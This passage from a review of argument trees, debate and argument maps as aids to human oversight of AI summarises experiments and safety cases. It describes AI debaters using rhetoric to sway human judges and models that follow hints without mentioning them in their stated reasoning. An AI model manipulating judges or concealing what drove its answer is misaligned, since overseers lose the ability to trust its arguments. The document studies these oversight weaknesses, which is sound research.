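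Sorting by rating adds to the problem, since readers see the leading items first and may never reach the others. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with songs by unknown bands. They divided thousands of listeners into separate groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. Success was more unequal and harder to predict when the website also sorted the songs by downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so in an argument tree, sorting by votes would probably do the most damage among claims of middling strength.

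Neither experiment used arguments about a question with a correct answer, so they show that ratings depend on history but not how often this leads people to a false conclusion. The news site's users also tended to vote up by default. Kialo asks its users how convincing and relevant a claim is, which might make them think harder before copying others. Still, the simplest precaution is to hide the votes until people have cast their own, and to list claims in random order until then so that the order doesn't give the totals away. In *Views you can use?* (2013), Sinan Aral, one of the experimenters, argued for studying how the herding works and designing rating systems to be fairer and harder to manipulate, rather than abandoning crowd ratings.

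### Rhetoric and speaking order in AI debates

A debate judge has no earlier votes to follow, but still hears one side first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The judges didn't see the story.

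For each story there was one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, which makes 68 in all. The manipulated debates used four kinds of rhetoric, applied to one side's arguments and rebuttals:

- Anchoring: the debater picks one point from its opening and keeps measuring everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as distorting the opponent's position or pretending that there are only two possibilities.
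- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- Verbosity: the debater argues at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after removing those who had read too fast or couldn't say what the story was about. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them:

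| Manipulation | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant. Anchoring may well work, but about 74 judges saw it, too few to be sure. This kind of anchoring tests whether a debater gains by returning to its own opening point. It does not test whether judges favour whatever they hear first, because both sides had already given their openings. The verbosity result is also hard to call a bias, since the longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason, which a sensible judge might give some weight.

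Liu and colleagues used six AI models to screen each manipulated debate before any person saw it. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI model, and unselected rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But the result is still relevant, because training an AI system to win debates would also select for successful rhetoric, with far more attempts.

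The raw figures suggest that the rhetoric mostly helped the second speaker. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time in plain debates, 67% when the first speaker used the rhetoric, and 50% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point average is half the gap between the last two figures. The rhetoric thus gave the first speaker no measurable gain, but the first speaker's lead disappeared when the second speaker used it. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% is imprecise, but the average may hide a large difference in the rhetoric's effect between the two positions.

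Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. These gaps could come from differences between the stories rather than from speaking order, because each story had a fixed order. The true side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always spoke second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy.

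With only four stories, the balanced design can't separate the effect of position from differences between the stories, although Liu and colleagues write that it lets them estimate that effect without confounding. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The last two had the same speaking order but differed by 22 points, as much as the whole order effect. If order made no difference and the researchers had picked at random which two stories would have the true side first, they would have picked the two with the highest accuracy one time in six. The reported significance level, below 0.001, doesn't account for this because it was calculated as if the judges were independent.

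There is some evidence that the stories were about equally hard. Visitors to a mystery website had read them in full and voted on who was guilty. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the real culprit got 84% and 53% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 86% and 58% in the others. This makes a real order effect more likely, but it isn't conclusive, because the judges saw only the facts the debaters chose to present, and an easy story can become a hard debate.

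### Evidence for the second speaker

Carro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order effect in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They had AI models debate subjective questions before an AI judge, either taking turns or writing at the same time. When the models took turns, the second debater had a significant advantage.

The two results may not conflict. A debater who speaks after the opponent can answer what the opponent has just said. In the detective debates, the AI systems wrote their arguments without responding to each other, and wrote their rebuttals to a fixed summary of the opponent's case. The second speaker therefore had the last word but little chance to use it, and any order effect came from the order in which people read the speeches.

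AI judges may also differ from people in which speaker they favor. The six models that screened the detective debates also judged the four plain ones, and they chose the second speaker 15 times out of 24. People reading the same four debates chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Twenty-four verdicts on four debates are weak evidence, but they agree with the results of Carro and colleagues. If the difference is real, a developer who tested a protocol only with AI judges could correct for the wrong bias.

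Early framing can also fade as a discussion goes on. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had three AI personas, a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, debate politics in all six speaking orders. Another AI model rated the attitude each persona expressed. Speaking order made a significant difference in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three personas started out further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, the closing remarks were much the same whether the neutral persona or one of the partisans had opened. These debates had no correct answer and no judge choosing a side, but they are a reason to test whether order effects last in longer debates.

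### What might help

A branch for other possibilities didn't make up for the branches missing from the fault tree, because people gave it too little probability. Having someone fill that branch with specific alternatives before anyone gives a probability would probably work better. For an AI-written tree, that could mean asking a different AI system, or a person who hasn't seen the tree, to list explanations from scratch and then comparing the lists. The number and wording of the new entries would still affect how much weight people gave them.

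Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. Analysts list all the hypotheses, fill in a table showing which evidence is consistent with each, and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Intelligence agencies taught the method for years with little evidence that it worked.

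Tests of the method were disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all the steps. Evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour one hypothesis was mixed, and there were some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts using the method were better at assessing which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall than those who used no particular method. Both groups gave more total probability to possibilities when these appeared separately, as support theory predicts.

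Simple arithmetic helped much more than the table did. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61%. This is a reason to correct and combine people's answers afterwards, whatever structure they used to reach them.

A developer can control for speaking order by running each debate in both orders with different judges. Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage of replying last, but a judge still has to read one of them first, so the reading order should vary too. Neither measure makes the judges more accurate. In the detective debates, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance. Suppose the order effect is real, and two independent judges see the same debate in opposite orders, with accuracies of 63% and 41%. They would disagree about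 52% of the time, and when they agreed, they would be right only 54% of the time.

Teaching judges to spot rhetoric may also help less than expected. The 30% of judges who correctly named the side using it chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but their verdicts were no more accurate. Judges were asked to name the side only after giving their verdict, so some may have found fault with the side they had already rejected. Almost half of those who saw a plain debate also reported noticing bias. Greater familiarity with the particular kind of rhetoric made no difference.

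Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards certain kinds of evidence, because judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nearly all of this advantage came from the necklace story, where marks left by high heels in the bedroom carpet pointed to the thief. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time. The others were right 25% of the time, and many of them were distracted by an innocent colonel's large pockets. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. A checklist telling judges to look for physical evidence would therefore have helped in the first story but probably not in the second. The researchers also propose that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before giving a verdict, but nobody has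 yet tested this in these debates.

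## Argument trees in public use: debate websites and safety cases

People also build argument trees outside experiments, on debate websites and in engineering firms that have to persuade a regulator that a system is safe. These trees can be far larger than any built in a two-hour experiment, and some guide decisions that lives depend on. But they rarely come with ground truth, so researchers usually can't tell whether the verdict a tree supports is true. They can still check whether someone who reads only part of the tree reaches the same verdict.

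### What Kialo's trees look like

Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, collected 2,959 public debates from Kialo, with 377,182 claims and 590,261 votes:

| | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in a debate | 56 | 305 | 3,539 |
| Depth of a debate, in levels | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| Direct replies to a claim | 0 | 3 | 152 |
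| Votes on a claim | 0 | 4 | 709 |

At least half of the claims on Kialo have no replies, and at least half have no votes. About half of all votes go to claims within three levels of the thesis. So when a claim deep in a tree has no rebuttal, the most likely reason is that few people looked at it.

Votes on a claim can be hard to interpret even when there are many of them. In a debate about eating meat, 185 people rated the claim that its taste brings many people pleasure. The most common scores were the lowest and the highest, with 66 people giving it 0 and 45 giving it 4. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average is 0.42, which looks like lukewarm agreement even though the voters disagreed sharply.

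Kialo lets users put one claim in several places, but Jeuris (2018) reports in *Socratrees* that they hardly ever do. Jeuris thinks people can reuse a claim only if it makes sense outside the discussion they wrote it for, a requirement Kialo doesn't enforce. So a statistic that bears on two branches probably appears twice and is counted twice.

Users of debate websites are self-selected. There is good data on this from Debate.org, where two people argued and others voted. The site hosted more than 78,000 debates between 2007 and 2018, but most users joined only a few and most debates drew very few voters, according to *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024). *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) classified 42% of the participants in its Debate.org sample as left-wing and about 31% as right-wing or radical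 right. Participants also chose their topics, sides and arguments. If left-wing arguments did better on such a site, nobody could tell from the records whether the arguments were stronger or the audience was more sympathetic to them.

### Whoever speaks last

Boschi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Who has the last word?*, asked where in a discussion a reader should look for the claims that survive criticism. They call a claim justified if nobody has attacked it, or if every attack on it has itself been defeated. In this example, each claim attacks the one above it:

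- The bridge is safe to open.
  - An inspector found a crack in a main girder.
    - The crack is only in the paint.
      - An ultrasound scan shows that the crack goes into the steel.

Readers have to work out the verdict from the bottom of the tree. Nobody has answered the claim about the scan, so it is justified. It defeats the claim about the paint, so the inspector's report stands and the bridge is not safe. A reader who stops one level early sees no answer to the claim about the paint, dismisses the inspector's report and concludes that the bridge is safe. A reader who stops after the inspector's report gets the right verdict, but only by luck.

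Real discussions mix attacks with support. In the model, a supporting reply has to be justified itself or the claim above it falls. Suppose a share *q* of replies are supportive and a reply is justified with probability *p*. The chance that one reply leaves the claim above it standing is then

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

A claim with *k* replies needs all of them to go its way, so its chance of being justified is this figure to the power *k*. The table shows the simplest case, in which every claim except the last gets exactly one reply:

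| Chance of being justified | 10% of replies supportive | 50% supportive | 90% supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Level 1 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Level 2 | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Level 3 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Level 4 (no replies) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the hostile discussion, the chance alternately rises and falls from level to level, because most replies defeat the claim above them and so restore the one above that. In the friendly discussion, it falls steadily towards the thesis, because claims near the top have more below them that could go wrong. Boschi and colleagues prove that the same three patterns hold whenever the number of replies follows the same distribution at every level but the last.

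Kialo doesn't meet that condition. In the 1,511 trees the researchers analysed, most of the justified claims were ones nobody had answered. Support and attack were fairly even in the vast majority of trees. In the few hostile trees, those with less than 30% support, the alternation appeared only when the researchers excluded unanswered claims.

They stress that "justified" doesn't mean true. In the bridge example, someone could add the false claim that the scan was of a different girder, and the bridge would count as safe until somebody replied. The verdict depends on who spoke last, which is the reverse of the usual worry about entrenchment. An AI system that can keep replying indefinitely would do well under such a rule.

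The rule also rejects a claim if someone refutes just one of its supporting arguments, even if the claim has ten. This treats independent reasons as if they were linked, the opposite of DF-QuAD's mistake. Boschi and colleagues chose the rule deliberately, as a sceptical stance for places where misinformation is common.

Thieyre and colleagues object to verdicts that flip whenever someone adds a claim, and prefer gradual scores. With a base score of 0.5 for every claim in the bridge example, DF-QuAD scores the root 0.5 on its own, 0.25 after the inspector's report, 0.375 after the claim about the paint and about 0.31 after the scan. The swings get smaller with each reply because the base scores are intermediate. If every claim starts at 1, the root's score goes 1, 0, 1, 0, exactly as under the stricter rule.

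### What to read first

Few people will read a debate with 300 claims, so the order in which a website lists them matters. *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* (Young, Joglekar and colleagues, 2021) compares the winning claims in a whole Kialo debate with those that seem to be winning after someone has read only part of it. It measures overlap as the number of claims in both sets divided by the number in either. In the bridge example, the winners are the inspector's report and the scan. After two claims, the overlap is one half. A reader who stops after three thinks the winners are the thesis and the claim about the paint, so reading the third claim reduces the overlap to zero.

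The table gives the average overlap after five comments and the average shortfall over the whole debate. The shortfall is how far the overlap lags behind the share of comments read, and it would be zero if nobody disagreed.

| Reading order | Overlap after five comments | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, jumping between threads | 0.172 | 0.112 |
| Oldest first, one thread at a time | 0.203 | 0.071 |
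| Best rated first, one thread at a time | 0.220 | 0.058 |

Young and colleagues emphasise that sorting by ratings beats sorting by age. The difference is statistically significant, but finishing one thread before starting another helped more. They also gave unrated claims a middling score and broke ties by age, so if about half of the claims had no votes, as in the later Kialo data, much of the "best rated" order was chronological.

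The trees were also small. The study removed blank comments and any replies dated earlier than the comments they answered, which broke 1,056 debates into 49,040 pieces. It used the 4,365 pieces with at least ten comments, which averaged 29 comments each. Many of them probably started partway down a debate, without its original thesis.

Thieyre and colleagues came to a different conclusion when they tested seven reading orders with gradual scores, calculated by DF-QuAD and two other rules. When they counted only errors about the thesis and the claims directly below it, the best order was to read all the claims on one level before going deeper, alternating between pros and cons and taking the best rated of each first. In the median debate, a reader following this order had to cover between 17% and 50% of the debate, depending on the rule, to get the same ranking of the top claims as from the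 whole debate. When they counted errors about every claim equally, reading one thread at a time did best, as Young and colleagues had found.

An overseer who wants a verdict on the root should therefore start with the top levels and read both sides, at least if the scoring rule is good. But part of the advantage of starting there comes from the rule itself. In the bridge example, DF-QuAD moves the root's score by 0.25 for the inspector's report and by only 0.06 for the scan, even though the scan is the best evidence available. Someone reading level by level would also reach the scan last. Debate instead follows a single path to the bottom, but an opponent with a reason to find the weak point chooses that path.

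### Creators, moderators and first replies

The oldest claims in a Kialo debate tend to support its thesis. When Thieyre and colleagues simulated reading in order of age, 62% of the claims added around the first ninth of a debate were pros. Over the whole of the median debate, pros outnumber cons by only 3% of the claims. The researchers suspect that whoever starts a debate adds the first arguments and tends to favour their own thesis. A reader who starts with the oldest claims and stops early would then get a slanted view, even if later contributors had corrected the balance.

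Moderators have more lasting influence, because they decide which claims to accept and rearrange the tree as it grows. Beck, Neupane and Carroll (2019), in *Managing conflict in online debate communities*, took part in Kialo for ten months and found that moderators take sides on the topics they moderate. Conflicts between moderators often came from opposing beliefs and values. They suggest displaying moderators' positions. Kialo's account on the forum LessWrong wrote that the creators of a discussion invite its editors, and that this hadn't led to much bias because one-sided discussions "look really stupid". The risk of looking stupid might deter someone from leaving out all the cons, but a tree with plenty of claims on both sides can still lack the most important one.

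Giving different groups different versions of the thesis, or different opening arguments, would test how much the first framing matters. Chaudoin and colleagues suggested doing both on Kialo, but none of the Kialo studies described here did so. We therefore still don't know whether first branches steer public argument trees.

The nearest evidence comes from an ordinary political forum. *The geometry of online conversations and the causal antecedents of conflictual discourse* (Santagiustina and Cruciani, 2026) used an AI model to rate how far each reply agreed with the post it answered in 62 climate change discussions. Branches whose first reply disagreed with the opening post stayed more quarrelsome. In those branches, replies also echoed the stance of the post they answered less than half as strongly as in branches that began with agreement.

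Despite its title, the study doesn't show that the first reply caused what followed. The same people may have kept arguing, and the researchers had no information about users' characteristics. The study measured agreement and tone rather than argument quality, so a quarrelsome branch could still have contained the better arguments.

### A dialogue instead of a map

Some designers hide the argument tree and have users argue with the system through a dialogue. Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve tested one such system, D-BAS, at the University of Düsseldorf in May 2017 (*Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*). The number of computer science students there had more than doubled in three years, and the department asked students how to improve the course and cope with the crowding.

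A user of D-BAS picks or writes a proposal and gives a reason for it. The system then presents one argument from an earlier participant and offers a choice of replies. The user can accept the whole argument, reject its premise, accept the premise but deny that it leads to the conclusion, say that a stronger argument supports the opposite conclusion, or move on. The user can then give a reason by choosing an existing statement or writing a new one, and the system picks another argument in response. D-BAS adds each new statement to the argument map, so users don't have to draw the map themselves.

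Only 47 of the site's 318 visitors logged in, which was required to add statements. They contributed 255 statements, including 22 proposals, even though the researchers had started the discussion with two proposals of their own. Most proposals drew more than ten statements.

Users rejected a premise 200 times, objected to the step from premise to conclusion 137 times, said that a stronger argument pointed the other way 56 times, and supported the argument 44 times. Nearly a third of the reactions were objections to that step, and Kialo's pros and cons can't record such objections. The researchers judged every reaction appropriate, but they were assessing their own system, and all the users had a background in computing.

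Users also moderated the discussion themselves. They proposed 25 edits and 5 mergers of duplicates, and accepted every proposal they decided on. The researchers agreed with those decisions, although some edits introduced spelling mistakes. Since nobody seems to have made a bad proposal, the test couldn't show whether users would have caught one. It also had no comparison group and no correct answer, so it shows that untrained people can produce a usable map through dialogue, but not that they reach better conclusions this way.

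### Safety cases and the missing case against

A safety case has a narrower purpose than a public debate, and its readers are expert reviewers. Engineers often set it out as claims, arguments and evidence. For the bridge, the top claim might be that it can carry normal traffic for ten years. The argument would be that the bridge can do this if its girders are strong enough now and inspectors will find any new crack before it becomes dangerous. The evidence would include load tests, inspection records and measurements of how fast cracks grow. Each piece of evidence may need its own argument, for example that the load test was as demanding as the heaviest traffic.

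Kialo trees contain about as many cons as pros, but a traditional safety case may contain no claims against its top claim. Any criticism then has to come from the reviewers.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments, including ones for air traffic control and a nuclear waste repository. The faults they found included missing key evidence, ambiguous language and conclusions that the reasons didn't support. A system with a faulty safety argument may still be safe, but the document gives less assurance than it seems to. These were finished documents by professionals, so laying out an argument formally had not been enough to expose its gaps.

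The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they ended up documenting what they already believed. The Review also found that QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, had not read the reports it was supposed to check.

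Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and confirmation bias leads them to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposed that engineers instead try to show how the system could become unsafe. The Nimrod case fits this criticism, but it also involved careless work and poor supervision, which could undermine any method.

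Defenders of safety cases have responded by including the doubts in the case. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, a case's writers list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, why the evidence might be unsound or why the conclusion might not follow. Confidence in the claim is supposed to grow as the writers eliminate them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also keeps defeaters in the record, so a reviewer can see which objections the writers considered and how they answered them.

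This gives objections a place in the tree, but the authors still have to think of them. Readers of the pruned fault trees gave too little weight to causes that had been left out, and a long list of answered doubts could likewise lead a reviewer to give too little weight to doubts that aren't listed. It would be safer for someone outside the project to list defeaters before seeing the authors' list.

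AI developers have begun to use similar documents, and the debate-based safety case sketch is one of several published outlines. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. It published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

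An internal team at Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR both reviewed the pilot report. They found weak points in its reasoning and evidence but agreed with its estimate of the risk of sabotage. Their agreement is some reassurance, but no one can check the estimate against a known correct answer. If the authors and both sets of reviewers had all overlooked the same danger, the published reviews would look much the same.

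## Experiments in which people read AI reasoning as an argument map

In two recent studies, researchers planted errors in an AI system's reasoning, showed people the reasoning as a diagram, and tested whether they noticed the errors. The diagrams helped people catch errors in verbal and arithmetical reasoning but made their decisions worse on visual puzzles.

### The Graphionale experiment

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 online workers 15 puzzles each. Some workers got verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Others got visual puzzles, in which they chose the picture that completes a pattern. The workers answered each puzzle, read an AI system's reasoning for an answer, and could then change their own. In five of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning was for a wrong answer.

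About half the participants saw the reasoning as a map, with lines of support and objection running from premises through intermediate conclusions to the answer. Each node showed only a few keywords until the reader pointed at it, and readers could collapse branches. The others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. GPT-5.4 wrote the map, then derived the text from it, so the two versions differed mainly in format.

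The table shows how the results for map readers differed from those for text readers, in percentage points. The starred figures follow from other statistics in the paper, which doesn't report them as significant effects.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong answer (over-trust) | −14 | +11* |
| Rejected the AI's right answer (under-trust) | +3* | +19 |
| Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong (error correction) | +13 | −23 |
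| Accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one (appropriate trust) | +3* | −17 |

On the hard verbal puzzles, over-trust fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. These are big effects for a change of layout. But each person saw only five wrong answers, so a fall of 14 points amounts to less than one extra rejection per person, and the overall verbal results barely reach statistical significance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the map helps only on hard verbal puzzles. This conclusion is less certain because each person saw only one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning.

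Appropriate trust on verbal puzzles barely rose, because two thirds of the reasoning was correct and map readers may have been slightly too suspicious of the correct reasoning. At face value, the estimates mean that a map would improve decisions overall only if the AI was wrong more than about 15% of the time. But the extra suspicion could easily be due to chance, and an overseer may care much more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting right ones.

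With both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that worked less well. On seven-point scales, map readers with verbal puzzles were 0.8 points less satisfied than text readers and found the reasoning more demanding. Map readers with visual puzzles were 0.7 points more satisfied and 1 point more engaged than text readers, although they also reported more effort.

### Why the effect reversed

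Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the map fits the problem. A verbal puzzle consists of inferences, and the map gives each one a node and each dependency a line, so a reader can follow the lines to the step that fails. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture, and the map turns it into statements that people have to check against the shapes while keeping track of the rest of the map. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures, including 27% of the text readers who commented. The map also did harm on easy visual puzzles, so difficulty alone can't explain the reversal.

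They also suggest that the visual maps gave people a false sense of understanding, since map readers spent 28 seconds on a puzzle and text readers spent 37. But a false sense of understanding should have made people accept more wrong answers, and the better-established effect is that map readers rejected more right ones. Some may have stopped checking the map and kept their own answer.

The benefit also depended on how much the reader enjoyed effortful thought, which participants had reported by rating statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". With verbal puzzles, people who scored high on this trait followed wrong answers about 20 points less often if they had a map, while the rest showed no reliable difference. But across both kinds of puzzle, high scorers also rejected more right answers when they had a map, and the trait did not significantly change the map's effect on appropriate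 trust. The map may simply have made these readers more critical.

An overseer of advanced AI would face a harder task than these readers did. The maps were small because ten people in an earlier design study had found large ones exhausting. Most readers also had a chance of solving the puzzles themselves, and anyone who did so before seeing the map counted as having corrected the error.

The planted errors were probably easier to find than errors in the work of an AI system that is trying to mislead, because GPT-5.4 wrote the cases for wrong answers without being told to hide the flaws. Debate experiments, by contrast, test arguments from AI systems whose goal is to win. In an audit of 60 maps supporting wrong answers, half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out something essential.

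The experiment also had no group that received only the AI's answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), adding written reasoning to an AI system's suggestions made tutors and online workers more likely to follow the wrong ones. A map could therefore work better than text and still be no better than showing no reasoning.

### Students checking arithmetic

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates each check ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. One group read plain text. The others could step through the solution as text with colour-coded quantities and a summary, as something like computer code, or as a graph linking each quantity to those calculated from it.

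| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The interactive text accounts for more than half of the graph's advantage over plain text, and the verdicts didn't differ significantly between the three interactive formats. The colours, summary and step-by-step display may therefore matter more than the graph. The verdicts are also a poor measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group. Finding the faulty step is a better test. (Zhou and colleagues print the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and response times, which is probably a copying error.)

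These students liked the graph, but Wang and colleagues' readers, who were given verbal puzzles, did not. The solutions the students read had only four to seven steps and no objections to keep track of. Wang and colleagues' readers complained most about branching, so people may like using a graph only until the reasoning branches and includes objections, as real arguments do.

### Maps that readers can change

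Participants in the Graphionale experiment could read the map but couldn't challenge it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces *argumentative language models*, in which the map determines the verdict and users can edit the map. An AI model writes one argument for a claim and one against, and may do the same for each of those arguments. It then scores every argument, the DF-QuAD algorithm combines the scores, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

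Freedman and colleagues proved that adding an argument for a claim, or raising the score of an existing one, never lowers the claim's final score. In one of their examples, the system wrongly labelled a claim false. A user cut the score of a fallacious objection from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changed to true. But the proof guarantees only the direction of the change, so the same edit to a sound objection could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

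Across three sets of claims, the system was about as accurate as the same models reasoning step by step in ordinary text. Much of this accuracy came from the starting score that the model gave each claim. GPT-4o judged 85% of medical claims correctly when asked directly, and 83% when it used a three-node map and set the starting score itself. When each claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell to 74%.

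The arguments can have little effect on a claim's score. For the true claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments added about 0.04. A user can see how the map produced the verdict, but not why the model gave the claim a fairly high starting score.

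*ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version that generates trees one or two levels deep. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a later system that applies the approach to choosing treatments for brain tumours. The system's developers, like Freedman and colleagues, left user studies for future work.

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from true-or-false claims to ordinary chat. The system gives each answer a map in one of four forms: a chain of logical formulas, a Bayesian network, a scored tree of pros and cons, or a Toulmin diagram. At the medium setting, three AI models vote on whether the map is valid, complete and readable, among other criteria. If most of them reject it, the model that wrote the map gets their comments and up to two attempts to repair it. Users see the votes and comments,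 along with the last version of the map if every repair fails.

In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim. In the repaired map, the claim that the researcher should accept scores 40%. The researcher then raises the score of a node about spare capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, which raises the claim's score to 52%, and sends the change to the model with a note. The model must adopt the edit or defend its original map. It adopts the edit and drops an objection about other commitments, and the claim's final score is 63%.

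The researcher presumably knows their own schedule, but on a technical question the user could be wrong, and a model that defers too easily would then make its answer worse. Nowak and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

The Glassbox researchers tested whether producing maps reduces accuracy, using two small models and three sets of questions. When Glassbox chose the form of the map, accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning in all six comparisons. With individual forms, it ranged from three points higher to five points lower. The researchers switched the judges off for this test, so it doesn't show whether the repairs help. They haven't yet compared the judges with human raters or tested whether the maps help people find errors.

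### What four experts made of GroundWork

Chat users start with an answer and may challenge the argument map of that answer, whereas lawyers and scientists more often start with documents. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and rebuttals from documents and arranges them by their roles in Toulmin's model. The AI can propose additions, but they enter the working argument only when the user accepts them.

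A count of supporting arguments can mislead, as one of the researchers' scenarios shows. A user asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against. Colouring the evidence by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. The case for the drug assumes that results in mice carry over to people, an assumption not stated in any of the papers, and a trial of one such drug in patients had failed. GroundWork marks the assumption as inferred, so the user can question it.

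Vink and colleagues then showed the system to a consultant, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist in sessions of about an hour. All four recognised their own reasoning in the map, but they wanted to build it in different orders. They also pointed out that the role of a piece of evidence doesn't determine its weight. The lawyer would give a Supreme Court ruling more weight than decisions of lower courts, and the immunologist wouldn't treat a paper as established evidence until other scientists had reviewed it.

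The consultant worried about handing over work that also helps a person understand the documents. Researchers on group mapping had the same worry about software drawing the map. The sessions were guided demonstrations, so they can't show whether experts reach better conclusions with GroundWork. Vink and colleagues caution that an explicit argument isn't necessarily correct.

### Whether the map shows what produced the answer

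A map may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led the AI to its answer. The wrong-answer maps in the Graphionale experiment couldn't be faithful, because the researchers chose the answers and GPT-5.4 then wrote a case for them. People still caught errors with these maps, so a map can be useful without being faithful. If a reader can check every premise and the premises guarantee the conclusion, it doesn't matter how the AI reached it. But most arguments only make their conclusions more likely, and then a reason left off the map could change the verdict. Faithfulness also matters if the overseer wants to know what the system will do next.

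Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show a model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation, and they haven't yet tested how closely the two match. Most of the evidence on this question comes from reasoning written as ordinary text. In a common test, researchers include a hint about the answer in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used only a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would use the hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of another AI model that had read all the reasoning. A map based on the written reasoning would have no node for a hint that the reasoning never mentions.

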